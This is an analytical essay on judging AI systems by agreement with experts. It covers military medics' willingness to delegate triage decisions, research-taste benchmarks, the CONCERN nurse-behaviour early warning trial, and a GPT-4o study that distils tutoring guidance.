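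*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines the trust that the programme measures as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether medics are more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they do, and they report results for 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. By then the programme was using four attributes: favouring patients who were not to blame, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties rather than staying with the current ones.

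The researchers first built a profile of each participant from a series of triage decisions. The participant then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated how far they trusted each one. Some systems were set to resemble the participant's profile, some were set to differ from it, and some had no target. Trust rose weakly with similarity. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

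The effect on delegation looks much larger. Participants who had to choose between a system that resembled them and the one with no target chose the similar one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's goal for its second phase was to raise this figure from 60% to 85%. The two results are compatible, because a slight preference that nearly everyone shares can decide most forced choices while hardly affecting ratings. A medic who trusted neither system still had to pick one, so the 85% does not show how many medics would let either system decide.

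McVay and colleagues also put medics in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move freely. The profiles predicted some of what the medics did, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This matters because people may choose differently in an emergency than in a written dilemma.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton. Medics first worked through scenarios on a desktop computer, which established their priorities, including how much weight they gave to a patient's likely quality and length of life. They then worked through mass-casualty scenarios in virtual reality. An AI system played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed from them, and participants decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They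 learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI system. Dstl's account of the trial, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Hiding the AI system's identity prevents participants' general opinion of AI from affecting their answers. But medics in the field would know that they were delegating to an AI, so the trial measures willingness to rely on a like-minded colleague. Some medics might refuse to let any machine decide who waits for treatment, however closely its decisions matched their own.

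Neither trial can show whether the decisions were good, because willingness to delegate measures trust, not correctness. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. A model with no target treated the thief first because his injuries were more serious, while the same model, set to favour the deserving, treated the other person first. A medic who shares that priority may well trust the model more with that setting, and the thief may die as a result. A medic who favours her own unit will tend to trust a system that does the same, but her trust does not help the wounded of other units.

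### Copying experts or seeing further

The argument for scoring AI systems by agreement with experts is strongest when the experts know more than they can say. A researcher may turn down a proposal because she has watched three similar projects fail, even if she cannot name what they had in common. Her choice reflects this knowledge, which a rubric would leave out. A system that predicted the choices of many such researchers on new proposals would probably have learned some of what they know.

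An answer key made from safety researchers' judgments may reflect fashions in their field as well as their knowledge. Safety researchers rarely find out whether a proposal they rejected would have worked, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for reliable intuition. Two researchers may agree because they share knowledge or because they have read the same papers. If a model notices a flaw that both overlooked, its answer counts as wrong under the key.

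Keys based on results can lead to very different conclusions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research judgment by what it achieved. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted their results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by at least two human experts. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did, with a margin from 1.15 to 4.37. This is consistent with the TASTE results, since TASTE tested other models on choosing projects rather than carrying them out. But an evaluator who had seen only the TASTE scores might have concluded that AI models lack research judgment in general.

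Experts' later behaviour can also serve as an answer key. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, particularly on concrete methods. Researchers commit months to the work they publish, so it may reflect more of what they know than a ten-minute opinion does. But published work also reflects what funders would pay for, and a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

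When outcomes are expensive to measure, an evaluator can still check a sample of the disagreements between the model and the key. Fable 5 disagreed with the TASTE key on about 37 of the 92 pairs. New researchers could read the case for each side without knowing which came from the model. If they often sided with the model, the key would need correcting, although a fluent argument might also persuade them when it was wrong. Carrying out the projects would give better evidence, but the human-written proposals behind TASTE allowed for four months of work and $15,000 of computing a month. Running both projects in ten such pairs could cost $1.2 million in computing alone.

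An easier check is to give the same experts the same questions again some weeks later. If a researcher reverses a fifth of her own choices, much of her disagreement with colleagues is noise, and combining several judgments will remove a good deal of it. If two researchers consistently give opposite answers, they hold different views, and averaging their answers would produce a key that represents neither. The evaluator should then score the system against each researcher separately, as *In the Moment* does with medics.

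## Systems that learn from what experts do

Developers can use experts' choices to build an AI system as well as to score one. A nurse who cannot say what worries him about a patient may still return to the bedside early, and the hospital's computer logs the time. A system that learns from such records could detect his worry without anyone having to describe it. In a large trial, fewer patients died on hospital units that had such a system. But the system relies on information from the experts' own actions, so its accuracy does not show that it could replace them.

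### What extra checks reveal

The best-tested example is CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains that the developers look for patterns in how clinicians use the hospital's computers, interpret those patterns as signs of what the clinicians know, and use them to predict what will happen to patients.

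The version they describe tracks how often nurses measured vital signs in the past 12 hours and whether they did so at common or uncommon times, but it does not use the values themselves. It also tracks whether nurses commented on a reading, gave an as-needed drug or withheld a scheduled one, and which topics their notes mention.

The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Its supplement, Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), gives two examples of telling behaviour. A nurse may take a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit requires them only every six. Or she may hold back metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. A pulse of 60 is normal for many people, so a score based on fixed limits would not flag it.

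The second nurse could easily explain her actions. CONCERN cannot distinguish an extra check prompted by an unverbalized cue from one prompted by an explicit reason or a request from the patient's daughter. It needs only a link between the behaviour and what happens next. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises a 2013 study that had found such a link. Patients who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs documented within 48 hours than those who survived.

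Nurses' behaviour may also give an earlier warning than vital signs do. In the 2021 evaluation, a high CONCERN score predicted deterioration 48 hours ahead about as well as a high vital-signs score did six hours ahead. However, the evaluation counted calls to the rapid response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care as deterioration. Nurses often make those calls, so part of the 42-hour lead may come from predicting what a worried nurse would do next.

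### The trial on 74 hospital units

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether showing the score to staff helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to use CONCERN or continue usual care. On the CONCERN units, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The system updated the icon every hour, and staff could click on it to see which factors had contributed to the score.

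| | CONCERN units | Usual care | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |

Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their average stays and adjusted ratio of 0.914 both imply 8.6%. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death prevented for every 250 patients.

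The extra transfers fit the researchers' preferred explanation, that doctors noticed the icon and moved patients to intensive care while treatment could still help.

### What the trial can attribute to the algorithm

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomize whole groups instead of individuals. This suits a hospital unit because its staff all work from the same patient list. If only half the patients on a unit had an icon, nurses and doctors might treat the other half differently too.

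A computer randomly assigned the units, so keen managers could not volunteer theirs, which is a good reason to credit CONCERN with at least some of the difference. But randomizing 74 units is more likely to produce unequal groups by chance than randomizing 60,893 stays separately. Twelve of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 CONCERN units. The researchers adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, which may be why the adjusted reduction in deaths is smaller than the raw 42%. They had also planned to compare each unit with its own previous six months, which would have shown whether the CONCERN units already had fewer deaths, but they dropped this analysis because so many patients moved between units.

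Those moves also complicate the count of deaths. The researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died. If a patient spent a week on a CONCERN ward, moved as planned to a usual-care unit and died there two days later, the death was counted under usual care.

More importantly, the analysis followed patients only until their first bad event. The 0.55% and 0.95% are therefore the shares of stays in which death came first, and they leave out patients who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Since CONCERN increased those transfers, it could have lowered the death count without saving anyone. Dividing the counts by the adjusted ratios suggests roughly 100 fewer recorded deaths and 100 more transfers than expected without CONCERN. If a third of those extra transferred patients died anyway, about a third of the apparent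 benefit would disappear. Sepsis also ended follow-up and was less common with CONCERN, which would make the benefit look smaller.

In a follow-up study on Columbia University's list, which covered 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, fewer patients died if they came from a CONCERN unit. This is somewhat reassuring, but the icon may have prompted doctors to transfer less ill patients, who were more likely to survive anyway. Comparing all deaths in hospital by the unit that first admitted the patient would be more convincing.

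The trial also excluded patients who had do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only orders before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss dying with patients earlier, the analysis would have excluded more of the CONCERN units' dying patients.

Even a perfect count would measure the combined effect of everything the CONCERN units received, which according to Rossetti included training sessions, posters, pocket cards and meetings with hospital leaders as well as the icon. The usual-care units did not see any CONCERN score, so the trial cannot show that a score based on nurses' behaviour worked better than one based on vital signs would have. It may have mattered more that doctors and nurses saw the same warning.

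An accurate warning does not always improve outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) tested a system whose alerts identified patients nearly nine times as likely to die as other patients. Notifying nurses of the alerts did not change how many of these patients died or went to intensive care. CONCERN may have done better because doctors saw its score too, but the trials differed in many other ways.

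A trial with four groups of units could separate these explanations. The first group would use CONCERN, and the second would see the same icon driven by a good vital-signs model. In the third, nurses would set the icon's colour with a worry score, and the fourth would have no icon. If the third group did as well as the first, hospitals could get the benefit by asking nurses how worried they are and showing doctors the answer, although nurses would have one more thing to record.

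### Nurses' behaviour combined with vital signs

Wan and colleagues compared the two kinds of information directly, using records of 63,285 intensive care admissions across the United States. The patient died or had a cardiac arrest in 5.4% of them. The models used information recorded at least 12 hours before the event or before the patient went home.

The main measure was the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) with sensitivity:

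F = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high.

| What the model used | Precision | Sensitivity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vital-signs score | 12% | 24% | 0.16 |
| How often staff recorded observations | 19% | 23% | 0.19 |
| Both | 26% | 28% | 0.25 |

Staff would get about seven false alarms for each correct one with the vital-signs score alone, and about three with both kinds of information. The combined model still missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated.

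The vital-signs score was a weak baseline, however. It adds up points from fixed ranges, and here it used only the latest readings and treated missing ones as normal. The behaviour model drew on 24 hours of records and learned its weights from the data. The combined model also learned new weights for the vital signs, so some of the improvement from 0.16 to 0.25 may come from using them better. To measure what behaviour adds, the researchers would need to compare the combined model with one trained on vital signs alone. The improvement from 0.19 to 0.25 is easier to interpret, but it shows that adding vital signs to behaviour helps, which is unsurprising.

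### Guidance from tutors' replies

CONCERN turns a nurse's behaviour into a score but does not identify what the nurse knew. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to put experts' knowledge into words.

The study used tutoring conversations in which children aged roughly six to eleven made math mistakes. In one, a child was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and the child answered ten. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked later how they would have responded, also praised the attempt but suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

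GPT-4o read 320 such conversations with both replies and wrote guidance on how experts respond to mistakes. For comparison, the researchers took guidance that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They recruited groups of people with no experience tutoring mathematics, gave each group different guidance, and had everyone reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

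| Guidance the novices received | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o, with the conversations, in any format | −0.09 |

The best guidance reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview guidance did. Most of this came from the gap in caring, which was 0.818 points smaller. The implied difference in usefulness was only about 0.2 points and was not statistically significant.

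### Recovered knowledge or a better fit to the criteria

Cho and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o recovered knowledge that the experts could not articulate. Some of their evidence supports this. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations helped novices less. GPT-4o's own replies were better when its guidance drew on dozens of conversations rather than one or two. Its guidance also led to more useful replies than two sets of general teaching tips from American colleges, by 0.4 and 0.6 points.

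But the novices improved mainly in warmth, which the experts could put into words. The interview guidance lists encouraging the student as a strategy and motivating the student as an aim, each among about ten other options. GPT-4o's guidance is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement. A novice can follow that instruction at once, and a grader who scores caring will reward it. About 60% of the replies novices wrote with this guidance opened with a phrase such as "Good try".

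The format of the guidance seems to have mattered as much as its source. When GPT-4o had to fit what it found in the same conversations into three steps, the format used for the interview guidance, its advantage disappeared. The fairest next comparison would have an editor rewrite the interview guidance as a list of eight plain instructions.

The general tips are a further reason for doubt. They were written by people who had never seen these tutors, yet replies based on them scored about as well overall as replies based on GPT-4o's guidance, because they were at least as caring. GPT-4o's own guided replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies, which is hard to explain if the experts' knowledge is what makes a reply good. The experts may have known things about teaching that earned no points under the criteria, such as when a child has had enough praise.

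GPT-4o was also grading replies that followed its own guidance. A different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. Eight people with tutoring experience also checked the grading on a sample of 40 replies. Their average ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the grader was less reliable on the quality that matters more for learning. These raters used the same definitions of usefulness and caring, so their check could not show whether these were the right things to score.

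The study therefore shows that a language model can turn examples of experts' work into instructions that novices find easy to follow, but it is weak evidence that the model recovered the experts' tacit knowledge. A stronger test would have GPT-4o write a second set of guidance from the same conversations with the labels "novice" and "expert" swapped. If that guidance worked just as well, it would suggest that the experts' replies had contributed little. Researchers should also test whether children solve the next problem after seeing the replies, since no child saw any of them in this study.

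### When the score belongs to the clinicians

A system can depend on experts' behaviour even if its developers never intended it to. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained a model on hospital bills from 42.9 million stays. Its inputs were each patient's background, how they had been admitted, and what the hospital had charged for on the first day. They included no test results or vital signs, so they could show that a doctor had ordered a blood test for a heart attack but not what the test found. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89. A published model that used full medical records had reached 0.95, though on different patients.

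Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe models that learn from what clinicians do as looking over clinicians' shoulders. They cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count, a test doctors often order to look for infection, were less likely to survive three years if the test was taken at an unusual hour than patients with an abnormal count. The hour was informative because a doctor had been worried enough to order the test then.

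A model that relies on such traces can mislead the people it learned from. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and gets a normal result. The doctor relaxes, but the model still reports a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. The doctor then orders more tests to find the reason for the high estimate, and those orders raise it further.

CONCERN depends on nurses by design. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti said that it "would not work without" nurses' decisions and expert opinions. According to the 2021 paper, the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and the system makes this visible to the rest of the team. It can therefore be very useful to a doctor who has not seen the patient, even if it gives the nurse almost no new information.

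The system also depends on nurses continuing to behave as they did in the training data. Nurses might learn that extra checks turn the icon yellow and do more of them to get a doctor's attention. The developers had planned to update the model every three months in case nurses changed how they documented, but found no need to when they reviewed it in the interim. The signal would also change if monitors started sending readings straight to the record, because the number of readings would no longer reflect how worried a nurse is about a patient, although the developers expect nurses to add more comments instead.

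Nurses may also give some patients more attention than others, and a model that relies on their attention could reproduce that inequality. The results so far are encouraging. A follow-up that Columbia University lists found a larger reduction in the risk of death among patients whose main language was not English.

### Removing the traces

A hospital that wanted to know whether a system could work with fewer nurses would have to test it without their traces. The evaluator could do this in four steps:

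1. Sort the inputs into those that every patient has on a fixed schedule and those that exist because someone made a decision. The second group includes extra readings, comments, notes, withheld drugs and non-routine tests.
2. Remove the second group completely. The result of a non-routine test has to go as well as the order, because it reveals that somebody ordered the test.
3. Train the model again on what is left. A model trained on full records might otherwise interpret the missing comments as a sign that the nurse was calm.
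4. Compare the new model with the original, and with one trained only on the traces.

The last comparison needs all three models. The AUCs below are invented.

| Inputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Traces only | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Everything except traces | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In both hospitals, a model using only staff behaviour can do nearly as well as the full system. The system in hospital A needs the traces, but the one in hospital B could get almost the same information from scheduled readings. The study of hospital bills corresponds only to the first two rows. It shows that models could be relying on clinicians' behaviour, but not how much worse they would perform without it.

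A quicker check is to edit the record of a stable patient. The evaluator adds two readings at three in the morning that repeat the previous values, then runs the system again. The patient's condition hasn't changed, so if the predicted risk rises sharply, the system is responding to the nurse's decision to take extra readings.

Removing the traces also removes some facts about the patient, because an extra reading shows a blood pressure as well as a nurse's concern. The hospital could avoid this by continuously monitoring every patient in the test, so that the system receives the same number of readings for everyone.

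The effects of the nurse's care are harder to remove. When a patient's oxygen level starts to fall, a nurse may turn up the oxygen supply to keep the reading normal, and mention this in a comment. Without the comment, the record shows a patient with normal oxygen, although the level would have fallen without the nurse. The test therefore shows how well the system predicts from scheduled data while nurses are looking after the patients, but not what would happen on a ward with fewer nurses.

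Short-staffed shifts can provide some evidence of whether the system depends on nurses' optional checks, because nurses with too many patients have less time for them. The evaluator could compare the system's sensitivity on short-staffed and well-staffed shifts for patients who were equally ill at the start. If sensitivity is lower on short-staffed shifts, the system is less reliable when the hospital needs it most.
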